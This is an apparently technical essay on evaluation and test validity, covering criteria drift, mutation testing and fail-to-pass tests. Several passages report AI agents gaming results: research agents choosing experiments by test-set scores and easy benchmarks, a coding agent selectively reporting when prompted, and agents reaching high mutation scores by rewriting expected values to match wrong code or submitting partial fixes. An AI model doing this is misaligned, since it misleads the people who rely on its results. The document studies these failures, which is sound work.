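Such a test is easily mistaken for an acceptance test, which shows that the code does what its users need, because the test runner counts both kinds in the same total. An agent could avoid the confusion by reporting them separately, for example by saying that 12 tests based on the shop's rules pass and that 40 recorded behaviours have not changed.

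### Criteria drift

People who judge an LLM's outputs often change their criteria as they go. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine professionals who had built LLM software. Each had up to 40 minutes to write automatic checks for GPT-3.5 Turbo's attempts to find up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, in each of 100 tweets.

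The participants used a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria they could edit and wrote several versions of a check for each one. Meanwhile, they graded outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the versions that agreed best with their grades.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, which in EvalGen meant starting the process again. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those where most entities were proper nouns. Another noticed that the LLM sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and had to decide whether the rule against hashtags covered this. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

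Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants had adapted theirs to the particular outputs they saw.

The study is good evidence that people revise their criteria, but nine short sessions can't establish the claim that "nobody can". A participant could have discovered the hashtag problem by reading the tweets, without seeing any LLM output. The study also did not test whether the later criteria were better. Accepting "most" instead of "all" may have corrected a rule that was too strict, or it may have lowered the standard to what GPT-3.5 Turbo could manage.

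Refusing to revise criteria can also distort grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

In a separate comparison, the researchers chose four criteria for product descriptions, and EvalGen turned them into checks that caught 73% of the bad descriptions. Nine checks from a fully automatic tool caught 49%, and each set wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. This suggests that having people choose the criteria helps. But two of the researchers had graded all 100 descriptions, so they may have fitted the criteria to the same outputs they used to measure the improvement.

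### Learning or overfitting

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, recorded people's criteria before and after they saw outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help from such professionals. Each participant worked on three requests to an LLM, such as one for advice about a breakfast cereal. Participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the request alone, then read three LLM answers and spent about 15 minutes revising or adding criteria. Five LLMs went through the same two stages.

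The dietitians wrote roughly as many criteria after seeing the answers as before, but on different subjects. The table gives the average number of criteria per dietitian for some of these subjects.

| Subject of the criteria | Written before seeing answers | Added or revised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Fitting the advice to the person | 2.2 | 1.0 |
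| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Understandable wording | None | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | None | 1.4 |

Some of the late criteria corrected the answers. After reading an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a rule against both. The answer prompted the rule, but the reason for it came from the dietitian's training. Other late criteria described something an answer had done. One answer began by saying whether the cereal was a good choice, and a dietitian then required every answer to begin the same way.

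The LLMs mostly wrote descriptive criteria. After reading answers to an algebra problem, one LLM required a response to identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next step. This was too narrow, because a teacher had already listed other valid next steps. In another case, an LLM required an explanation involving the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, but a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term.

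Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are genuine drift or overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting known data so closely that the result works badly on new data. They can't tell from their study, because they did not apply the criteria to new answers or check whether the later criteria produced better judgements. They also used LLMs from 2024 with only a simple prompt.

It helps to ask whether the author could defend the criterion to someone who had not seen the output. The dietitian could defend a criterion about carb cycling by explaining its risks. The LLM could not justify requiring multiplication by 4 without explaining why other correct steps should fail.

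### Rubrics written with the answer in view

Many developers now have LLMs write rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points or weights. *CriticGen* (2026) describes a system that writes a new rubric for each question and answer. The criteria depend on the answer by design and refer to the particular faults that might appear in it.

This makes sense for feedback, since a writer wants to know what to fix in the current draft. But it makes scores harder to compare. If two answers to the same question receive different rubrics, one may score higher only because its rubric was easier.

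Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, also let an LLM see sample answers, but they use one rubric for every answer to a question. Their method starts with five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one. An LLM reads the stronger model's answers and drafts five rubrics. A second LLM then checks each criterion against all eight answers, and the method calculates

*e*(*c*) = (pass rate of the stronger model's answers on *c*) − (pass rate of the weaker model's answers on *c*)

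If four of the five stronger answers and one of the three weaker ones meet a criterion, *e* is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The method keeps the draft with the highest average, adds missing criteria, and removes any criterion that has an *e* below −0.10 or that an evasive answer could meet.

This procedure could reward a habit of the stronger model that has nothing to do with quality. If that model always uses headings and the weaker one never does, a criterion requiring headings gets the highest possible value, 1. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore had to test the finished rubrics on other answers. They used them to rank a separate set of answers from many models, then compared the rankings with those from rubrics written by human experts. Agreement was 9% higher than for the best rival method.

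That result supports the method as a whole, but not every rubric it produces. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, recommends dividing the data by task instead of by student script. New answers to an old question can show that a rubric works for that question, but showing that the method of writing rubrics works in general requires new questions. The review also accepts that some qualities of legal answers, such as persuasiveness, may be hard to capture in criteria fixed in advance.

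### Research agents that choose among results

An AI system that runs its own experiments can produce many results and choose which one to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan experiments, write the code and draft a paper. The researchers invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen it in training.

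Machine-learning researchers normally train models on one part of their data, use a second part (the validation set) to choose among them, and keep a third (the test set) for a final measurement. Choosing a model by its test score makes the final measurement too favourable.

To see whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and picked five candidate experiments from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so the best candidate by training and validation had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before. The table shows the results of 200 choices per system in each condition.

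| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best by training and validation, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best by training and validation, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst by training and validation, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst by training and validation, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems were clearly using the test scores. How much this exaggerates a result depends partly on the size of the test set. Suppose five models each have a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors. On average, the highest of their five scores will be about 4.7 percentage points too high with 100 test items, but about 0.5 points with 10,000, the number in this experiment.

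Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose flattering measures. They gave the systems two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and altered the test data so that results looked worse on one of them. When the instructions listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the worse score. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the condition, it replaced both with measures of its own.

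The choice of benchmark was more worrying. The AI Scientist v2 chose datasets from the easiest of five levels 47.1% of the time when it could see the best previous scores, and 18.0% of the time when it could not. It made this choice before running any experiment, but the previous scores already showed which datasets were easy.

Later work sometimes overstates these findings. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites the study as evidence that such systems often p-hack, meaning they try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. But Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 received the test scores because of how their developers built the selection step, and both systems used models that are now old.

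In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had studied with the same data. Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) each analysed the data 20 times. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 10% of its runs. When the prompt told it to look for supporting findings, the share rose to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed.

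Claude Code did this by leaving out its decision rule, which says what results would count as support. Such a rule might require four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant. Without one, the agent could pick whichever estimates suited the conclusion. It had many to choose from, since its neutral runs had averaged 53 analyses each, compared with 20 in its plans, and about a fifth of the estimates were negative and significant.

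The change followed an explicit instruction, so it does not show that agents choose results selectively on their own. A prompt that gave the agents a researcher's anti-immigration views did not change either agent's verdicts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports the opposite of selective reporting in two case studies, where agents dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results. The researchers found this by reading the agents' code and exchanges with the model.

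### When a revised criterion counts as evidence

A workable rule is to let a revised criterion guide the next attempt immediately, but to count a pass as evidence only if the output did not shape the criterion. The author should also record the change and the reason for it.

Suppose an author sees an output *y*₁ and sets a criterion *g*(*y*₁) that it passes. A later output *y*₂ has to meet a criterion that was already fixed, so the relevant probability is

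*f* = P( *y*₂ meets *g*(*y*₁) | *y*₂ is faulty )

This can be well below 1, provided *y*₂ does not simply repeat the faults of *y*₁. Running the same program again or asking an agent to rename a few variables doesn't produce a new output in this sense.

Thomas and colleagues tested a strict version of this idea for research that uses LLMs to label data. A researcher fixes and publicly registers the prompt and all other settings, then runs the study on the next suitable LLM to be released. To measure how much protection this gives, the team tried 11 combinations of settings on two tasks with no real effect to find. One task was to identify AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which the team presumed were all written by people. The other was to judge which of two days' food lists had fewer calories, where neither day was lower on average.

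Combinations that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the food lists. In a preregistered test, six of seven false effects disappeared on the next model, Grok 4.20.

Part of this is chance. The food task had 100 pairs of lists, and a result counted as a false effect if the LLM chose the second day at least 53% of the time. Choosing by coin toss would produce that result about 31% of the time, so it would fail to repeat it about 69% of the time. This doesn't count against the rule, since new outputs are supposed to expose lucky results. But about a quarter of the false effects carried over, which shows that new outputs can share the errors of the old ones.

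New outputs can't show that the revised criterion is the right one. Suppose 60 of 100 outputs pass when all entities must be proper nouns, and 85 pass when only most must be. The rise doesn't show that the LLM improved, because only the criterion changed. If 80 of 100 new outputs pass the revised criterion, that is good evidence of how often the LLM meets it. But if "most" is too lenient, it will be too lenient for the new outputs as well. To judge whether it is, a reader needs the recorded reason for the revision.

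*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for people who use LLMs as judges, includes questions about whether the user changed the criteria after adjusting the judge and what made them stop. Such records help other people find problems. When Luo and colleagues had an LLM look for four kinds of error in AI-written research, it was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and the logs of each step. Even with the code and logs, it raised false alarms on 30% of the sound projects.

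### Hard cases

A test written in response to a bug report can provide good evidence of a fault, even though it seems to break the rule because it is applied to the output that prompted it. Someone saw `equals` return false for two equal texts and wrote a test, which fails. That failure is good evidence because the expected value comes from Apache's description and would have been the same whatever the function returned.

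A pass after the repair should be interpreted with more care, because whoever repaired the code has seen the test and could have fitted the code to it. The developer should also try other texts that the repairer has not seen.

Correcting a bad test after it rejects a solution can be justified in the same way. In the pylint example from SWE-bench, the test requires a function name that doesn't appear in the problem report, and anyone can confirm this without knowing which model failed.

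Reviewing only the failures biases the score upward. Suppose that out of 100 tests, ten are too strict and ten are too lenient. A team that investigates only failures will find many of the strict tests and none of the lenient ones, because faulty code passes a lenient test. Every correction will raise the score. The team should examine a random sample of passes just as closely.

Sometimes a target turns out to be unreachable. Suppose a shop wants its payment page to load within one second. An agent gets it down to 1.4 seconds and proposes a new limit of 1.5, because the payment company's server alone takes 0.9 seconds. The reason may be sound, and the shop's owner can decide to accept the page. The agent should still report that the page missed the original limit and that the owner later raised it. The new limit can then properly test the next version.

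The rule is hardest to apply when there will be only one output, such as a report on a particular accident, because there will be no later report on which to test the revised criteria. If a reader decides after seeing a draft that the report should discuss staffing, the author can add it, but the fact that the finished report discusses staffing is not independent evidence of its quality. A second reader who knows the report's purpose but has seen neither the draft nor the revised criteria can still give a useful judgement.

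A team with many outputs can plan for revision by setting some aside. It might use 20 of 100 summaries to work out what it wants, finalize the criteria, and only then look at the other 80. If those 80 reveal another problem, the team can revise the criteria again, but it will need new summaries to test the revised criteria.

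## Checking tests by breaking the code

A developer who takes over a set of tests often can't find out whether the author saw the code's output before writing them, but they can check whether the tests fail when the code is wrong. A crude way to do this is to replace a function with a stub. Finer methods run the tests on an unfinished program, an old version with a known fault, or many copies of the current code, each with a small error added.

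Suppose a shop's rule gives 10% off any price from 100 upward, but its code gives the discount only above 100:

```python
def to_pay(price):
    if price > 100:          # the rule requires >=
        return price * 0.9
    return price
```

A price of exactly 100 should come down to 90, but `to_pay(100)` returns 100. Here are three possible tests at that price:

```python
assert to_pay(100) is not None
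assert to_pay(100) == 100
assert to_pay(100) == 90
```

Only `== 90` checks what the rule requires.

### Seeing a new test fail

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test, watches it fail, and then writes the code that makes it pass. Kent Beck, who popularised the method, sets out the steps in *Canon TDD*. He considers it a mistake to paste the program's computed values into the test as expected values, because this defeats the double checking that gives the method much of its value.

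Watching a new test fail also checks the test itself. *The Art of Agile Development* advises programmers to investigate if a new test passes immediately or fails in an unexpected way, since the test may be broken or may check something else.

The reason a test fails matters because any test of a missing function fails, whatever it asserts. *A red-green-refactor checklist* (2019) describes a function that should turn the number 1 into the text "1". The programmer's editor had created a placeholder that threw an error, so the first run stopped before it reached the assertion. Once the placeholder returned empty text, the assertion itself failed, which showed that it could reject a wrong answer.

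Suppose the shop's programmer starts with a placeholder for `to_pay` that returns 0. The test with `is not None` passes, which shows that it is too weak. The wrong test, `== 100`, and the right one, `== 90`, both fail, so the programmer can't tell them apart at this step. The programmer is less likely to write `== 100` because there is no output of 100 to copy yet, but could still write it after misreading the rule.

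Coding agents can follow the same steps. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an agent to base its assertions on the problem report, "never from what the code currently returns". The agent must also confirm that the test fails for the right reason rather than, say, a faulty import. However, an agent given this prompt may not carry out every step. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes declaring a test-first method from running the test to see it fail. A developer can check the agent's log for the failing run.

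Even an agent that sees its tests fail may later revise them along with the code. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes one that does. In most of its unsuccessful attempts, the finished code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's hidden ones. The agent's tests and code had become consistent with each other, but both missed some of the required behaviour.

### Running a test on the version before a fix

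If the code already exists, a developer can run a new test on the version with the fault and again on the repaired version. Suppose a customer complains about paying 100, and a developer changes `>` to `>=`:

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| `to_pay(100) is not None` | Passes | Passes |
| `to_pay(100) == 100` | Passes | Fails |
| `to_pay(100) == 90` | Fails | Passes |

Only `== 90` fails before the fix and passes after it, which makes it a fault-revealing test. Researchers call this pattern "fail-to-pass" and commonly use it to judge tests that LLMs write from problem reports.

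Some systems also check why a test fails. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes a system that accepts a failing test only if the failure matches the problem report. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) sets the same condition and forbids mocking the function under test, so that the failure has to come from the faulty code.

The fail-to-pass check works only if the fix is right. *Automated Generation of Issue-Reproducing Tests by Combining LLMs and Search-Based Testing* (Kitsios, Castelluccio and Bacchelli, 2025) presents BLAST, a tool that writes tests from a problem report and its proposed fix. One part of BLAST runs the fixed code, records the results as expected values, and keeps the tests that fail on the old code. Such a test shows that the two versions differ, but not which is right. If the shop's developer had mistakenly set the discount to 20%, a test that expects 80 would have failed before the change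 and passed after it.

BLAST produced a fail-to-pass test for 151 of 426 past issues (35.4%). In a small three-month trial in three open-source projects, it proposed tests for 11 of 32 new fixes. All 11 tests had met the fail-to-pass condition, but the developers judged only six valid.

### Tests that accept a wrong fix

A fail-to-pass test can have the right expected value and still accept a wrong repair. Suppose a developer corrects the comparison in `to_pay` but also replaces `price * 0.9` with `price - 10`. The test with `== 90` passes, but a price of 200 now becomes 190 instead of 180.

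*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) describes a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, that sometimes left out the brackets around a denominator when printing a formula, which changed the formula's meaning. One LLM-written test checked only that the output differed from the known wrong text. It failed on the faulty code and passed on the human-written fix, but it also passed on a wrong fix that avoided the problem by simplifying the formula before printing it. A stricter test checked the exact output for two formulas and rejected the wrong fix.

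To measure how often this matters, the researchers had an LLM write plausible but wrong fixes for real problems. They counted how many of these fixes passed each generated test but failed the project's own tests. They then split 1,104 fail-to-pass tests into a rigorous half, which few wrong fixes passed, and a lax half, which more passed. Finally, they gave each test to an agent running GPT-5-mini and asked it to repair the fault.

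| Test given to the agent | Repairs that succeeded without the test | Repairs that succeeded with the test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass, rigorous | 67.3% | 75.8% | +8.5 |
| Fail-to-pass, lax | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.0 |
| Not fail-to-pass | 44.5% | 40.9% | −3.6 |

The lax tests did not help. Part of the contrast comes from the method, because the researchers used the projects' own tests both to sort the generated tests and to judge the repairs. A generated test that agrees with the judging tests is likely to help an agent pass them. Still, the result shows that a test can fail before a fix and pass after it without being a useful guide.

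A test may also cover only part of a problem. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes a generator that wrote a single test for a report with several requirements. The agent edited one file, saw the test pass, and submitted its work with the rest of the problem unsolved.

The check is weaker still when one agent writes both the fix and the test. In another experiment in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, the agent's fix was wrong in 38.3% of cases and its test was wrong in 27.7%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 10.6% of cases (0.383 × 0.277). Both were wrong in 19.9%, nearly twice as many. The agent probably misreads the bug report and repeats the mistake in both, so a wrong test can fail on the old code and pass on a wrong fix.

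### Mutation testing

Mutation testing extends the idea from one faulty version to many. According to Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, it goes back to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. The procedure is:

1. Run the tests on the present program. They must all pass.
2. Make many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as `>` to `<` or "and" to "or". These copies are the mutants.
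3. Run the tests on each mutant.
4. If at least one test fails, the tests have killed that mutant. Otherwise, it has survived.
5. Calculate the mutation score.

If *M* is the number of mutants, *K* the number that the tests kill, and *E* the number that behave exactly like the original program, then

mutation score = *K* / (*M* − *E*)

The formula leaves out the *E* equivalent mutants because no test can tell them from the original code. Each of the other mutants changes the code's behaviour, so any that survive are changes the tests would miss.

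Mutants are much simpler than many real faults, but two assumptions justify using them. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct code that a few small changes would repair. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests that detect simple faults also detect most complex ones. In one experiment that Jia and Harman cite, tests designed to kill mutants with one change also killed over 99% of those with two or three.

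That experiment used a few small programs and only artificial faults. Mutation testing is also little help in finding missing features. If a programmer forgot that some products are exempt from the discount, no small change to `to_pay` would add the exemption, so no surviving mutant would reveal that a test for it is missing.

### Full coverage with a low score

Coverage shows which lines ran, while the mutation score shows whether the tests would fail if those lines changed. Suppose a tool makes four mutants of `to_pay`, and a developer compares two pairs of tests. One pair checks only that the results for 200 and 50 are not `None`. The other checks that these results equal 180 and 50.

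| Change to the code | Pair with `is not None` | Pair with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | Survives | Survives |
| `>` becomes `<` | Survives | Killed |
| `price * 0.9` becomes `price / 0.9` | Survives | Killed |
| The last line returns `None` | Killed | Killed |
| **Mutation score** | **25%** | **75%** |

Both pairs have full coverage, since 200 takes one path through the function and 50 takes the other. But the `is not None` pair would pass for almost any price the function returned. The pair with exact values misses only the `>=` mutant, which differs from the present code only at 100, a price that neither pair tries. That result is useful because it directs the developer to 100, where the code is wrong.

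### A correct program counted as a mutant

The developer now adds a test at 100 to the pair with exact values. The table shows the effect of each of the three candidates.

| Added test | On the present code | On the mutant with `>=` | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `to_pay(100) is not None` | Passes | Passes | 75% |
| `to_pay(100) == 100` | Passes | Fails | 100% |
| `to_pay(100) == 90` | Fails | Passes | 75%, with this test left out |

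The mutant with `>=` is the correct program. The wrong test, `== 100`, kills it and raises the score to 100%. The right test, `== 90`, fails on the current code, so it can't count toward the score.

This follows from the definition. A test *t* kills a mutant *m* of the code *c* only if

*t* passes on *c* and *t* fails on *m*

Every test that raises the score therefore agrees with the present code on the inputs it tries, even if the code is wrong there. A fault-revealing test fails on *c*, so it adds nothing to the score. But a fault-enforcing test, like the one that expected 8π for a circle's area, can raise the score as much as a correct test.

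Jia and Harman say that if the program fails its tests at the start, somebody has to repair it before the analysis continues. After a developer repairs it, the `== 90` test passes and kills the mutant that changes `>=` back to `>`. But an agent that must produce passing tests with a high mutation score can also reach 100% by changing the test's expected value from 90 to 100 instead of repairing the program.

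### Equivalent mutants and cost

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives an example of an equivalent mutant. A loop counts up from 0 in steps of one and stops when `index == 10`. Changing the condition to `index >= 10` does not change the program's behavior, because the loop still stops when the counter reaches 10.

No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, since deciding whether two programs always behave the same is impossible in general. A tool may therefore include some equivalent mutants in the total when it calculates the score. For example, if `to_pay` accepts only whole numbers, changing `price > 100` to `price >= 101` has no effect. With this as a fifth mutant, tests that killed the other four would score only 80%.

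Instead of checking mutants by hand, researchers often assume that any mutant the project's full test suite misses is equivalent. Inozemtseva and Holmes did this for five Java projects and classed between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants as equivalent. They acknowledge that this method tends to overestimate the number of equivalent mutants, because some missed mutants will be faults that the project's tests should have caught.

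Running time is the other obstacle. One of the five projects, Closure Compiler, had 30,779 mutants. If its tests took one minute to run, running them on every mutant would take 21 days. Using a random sample of mutants takes less time, and Jia and Harman cite a finding that a 10% sample was only 16% less effective than the full set. Tools can also save time by running only the tests that reach the changed line.

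### Whether coverage and mutation scores predict fault detection

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied whether higher coverage makes human-written tests more effective. They drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the five projects' suites and compared each set's coverage with the share of mutants it killed. Sets with higher coverage usually killed more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and the share of mutants killed was mostly low to moderate. Comparing only sets of the same size lowered the correlation from at least 0.80 to about zero in Joda Time, a library for dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 in Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but should not be a quality target.

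Their study used mutants as a substitute for real faults. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with real faults and LLM-written tests, in the study that compared two opposite tests of `StringUtils.equals`. As in their study of how faulty code misleads models, 11 models wrote tests for 318 Defects4J methods, from both the faulty and the corrected versions. Some models worked both with and without extra reasoning, making 13 settings, and the full set came to 101,123 tests. A fault counted as detected if at least one test was fault-revealing.

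The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the share of faults detected, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. "Weak" means below 0.4.

| Comparison | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Between model settings, correct code shown | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Between random groups of test suites from all models, correct code shown | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Within a single model, correct code shown | Weak | Weak |
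| Any of these, faulty code shown | Weak | Not applicable |

When the models saw correct code, those with higher average coverage and mutation scores also wrote tests that detected more faults. These measures can help a team choose a model for writing regression tests. But the correlation is based on only 13 points, some from the same model. The standard formula, which assumes independent points, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.86. The weak correlation within a single model matters more to a developer who has already chosen one and wants to know whether its latest tests are good.

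When the models saw faulty code, higher coverage was at most weakly related to detecting the fault. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores in this case. Mutation testing would have required them to remove every test that failed on the faulty code, including those that exposed the fault.

The newer study's results look more favourable to coverage than those of 2014, but the methods differ. Inozemtseva and Holmes sampled tests from a whole project, so a larger sample reached more code and killed more mutants. In the newer study, each set of tests covered one method, and its size had little relation to its mutation score or its success at finding faults. The newer study found strong correlations when it compared tests from different authors, which the older study didn't do. The older study's low to moderate correlations are closer to the newer study's results within a single model.

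### Mutation-guided tests at Meta

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta has used mutants to decide which tests to write. Its system, ACH, starts from a description of an earlier fault, in this case a privacy violation. An LLM writes a version of an existing class with a similar fault, and ACH keeps that version only if the existing tests do not detect the fault. ACH also prompts the LLM to judge whether the faulty version behaves differently from the original. The LLM then writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the faulty version.

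Equivalent mutants do little harm here. ACH keeps a test only if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant, which proves that the two differ. If the LLM mistakes an equivalent mutant for a valid one, ACH wastes some effort but doesn't submit a useless test as a result.

Between October and December 2024, ACH examined 10,795 classes from Meta's apps and devices, including WhatsApp and Instagram. It produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed, classified 4,660 of them as different from the original, and wrote 571 tests that each killed one. Of these tests, 277 (49%) executed no new lines, so a generator that kept only tests that raised line coverage would have discarded them. At review events, engineers from WhatsApp and Messenger accepted 73% of ACH's tests and judged 36% relevant to privacy.

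ACH protects code against future faults but not existing ones. Its prompt describes the existing class as "original" and "correct". If that class already leaked private data, a test that required the leak could pass on the original and kill a mutant that removed the leak. Engineers might catch such a test in review, but ACH's own checks would not.

### Tests meant to fail

Meta's later work looks for faults in changes that engineers have just proposed. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes hardening tests, which guard against later changes, from catching tests, which look for new faults in the proposed change. A catching test is meant to fail on that change, so engineers can't add the two to the project together.

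*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of writing such tests. The first treats the proposed change as a mutant of the old code and looks for a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new. The second has an LLM infer the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary, then list what could go wrong. The LLM puts those faults into the old code to make mutants, writes tests that kill them, and runs the tests on the proposed change.

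A test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one is a "weak catch". It is a "strong catch" only if the failure reveals a real fault. Suppose the old version of `to_pay` correctly used `>=` and an engineer accidentally changed it to `>`. A test that expects 90 would be a strong catch. If the old version wrongly used `>` and the engineer corrected it to `>=`, a test that expects 100 would also fail, but the failure would be a false alarm.

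The researchers analysed 22,126 tests. Weak catches made up 0.2% of a baseline group, whose tests had failed on a proposed change by accident. They made up 0.8% to 2.0% of regression tests written without knowledge of the change, 2.5% of tests that treated the change as a mutant, and 6.4% of tests based on the change's purpose and risks.

To find out which catches were strong, the team picked promising cases and contacted 41 engineers. It began by describing the change in behaviour, rather than showing them a test, and asked whether they expected it. For example, the team might say that an expression that used to be true was now false. Eight engineers (19.5%) confirmed a fault, and four of the eight faults would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed at most a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

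These results are useful, but the study can't show how many faults the tests missed. The method also detects only differences between versions. If the old code and the new code both charged 100 at a price of 100, no test that passed on the old version could reveal the mistake. This work differs from ordinary mutation testing because the team keeps the failing tests and asks a person who knows the purpose of the change to supply the right answer.

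### The test-writing tasks in SWE Atlas

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tasks from the company Scale AI, uses a simpler form of mutation to grade coding agents. In 90 of its tasks, an agent must write tests for existing code. The agent's tests have to pass on the working code and fail after the graders replace the relevant part with a stub. An LLM judge also checks whether the tests cover a list of cases that experts consider necessary.

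The best system, GPT-5.4 in Codex, succeeded in 44.4% of its attempts. All eight models compared under the same conditions met the stub requirement more often than they covered every necessary case, usually by about 10 to 15 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

One task involved a function that processes incoming email in paperless-ngx, a document manager. GPT-5.4 tested it on messages that somebody had already read, and asserted that the function returned 0, made no calls to the mail server, and left two messages in the mailbox. All three assertions still held after the graders replaced the function's body with `return 0`. The expected values may well have been right, but a working function has nothing to do with messages that are already read. The experts' tests used situations where the function has a visible effect, such as deleting messages so that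 a mailbox shrinks from three messages to one.

The stub requirement exposed these weak tests, but it would still accept a wrong expected value such as the one in `to_pay(100) == 100`.

### Mutation score as a target

Goodhart's law applies directly if a developer tells an agent to raise the mutation score, because the score's definition stays fixed while the agent changes the tests. The easiest way to raise the score is to copy the program's output. An agent could run `to_pay` on every whole number from 1 to 200 and write 200 assertions from the results. These would kill all four mutants, but they would also require the program's wrong answer at 100.

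The same pressure favours checks that are too narrow. A test that requires the exact wording of an error message kills a mutant that changes the wording, while a test that checks only the error's type does not.

Raghavendra and colleagues warn that developers may fit future models to SWE Atlas if it becomes a target, though they mainly mean its rubrics and choice of projects. At Meta's review events, engineers rejected about a quarter of ACH's tests, so killing a mutant doesn't by itself make a test worth keeping. Neither study measured how many wrong expected values an agent writes when it has to maximise a mutation score.

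There is some evidence that mutants can be a useful target if the first test is based on the problem report. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* presents CoHarden, a method in which an agent writes this test before attempting a fix. It then writes the fix, makes faulty variants of it, and strengthens the test, repeating the process until the new test no longer accepts variants that the previous one rejected. With GPT-5-mini, CoHarden solved 69.4% of the problems, about eight percentage points more than the same agent did when it simply wrote a fix and a test together. The evaluation used the projects' own tests, so the gain doesn't depend on the tests that the agent wrote.

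But CoHarden makes the variants from the agent's own fix. If the agent misread the report, one of the variants could be the correct program, like the mutant of `to_pay` with `>=`.

A developer can avoid this trap by checking what the code should do before writing a test to kill each surviving mutant. In `to_pay`, the present code leaves a price of 100 at 100, while the mutant reduces it to 90. Under the shop's rule, 90 is correct, so the developer writes `== 90`, sees the test fail, and repairs the code.

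## Keeping the criterion independent of the output

The developer could correct `to_pay` because the expected value of 90 came from the shop's rule. Running a test on mutants or old versions shows whether the test detects a change in behaviour, but not which behaviour is right. To know that, a developer needs a source for the expected value other than the program's output.

A test can be independent of the output in three ways. Independence of order means the author fixes the criterion before the code exists. Independence of information means the author never sees the code or its results. Independence of author means a person or model other than the programmer writes the test.

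An agent that writes tests from the shop's rule in a new session has independence of information, even if the code is already finished. A second model that reads the finished code before writing tests has only independence of author. Some systems combine several kinds of independence. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), a testing agent writes its tests before a coding agent starts, and never sees the code or the results of running it.

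### Which kind of independence matters most

When the code is faulty, the evidence suggests that tests catch more faults if the model writing them has not seen the code. In Konstantinou and colleagues' study, tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of faults, compared with 14% when the models had seen the faulty code, even in a new session.

Telling an agent to ignore the code's behaviour has a different effect from hiding the code. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a requirement and a version of the code that might not meet it, and told them to treat the requirement as the standard. Each agent's checks had to reject a faulty version and accept correct ones, including versions that differed only in details the requirement left open.

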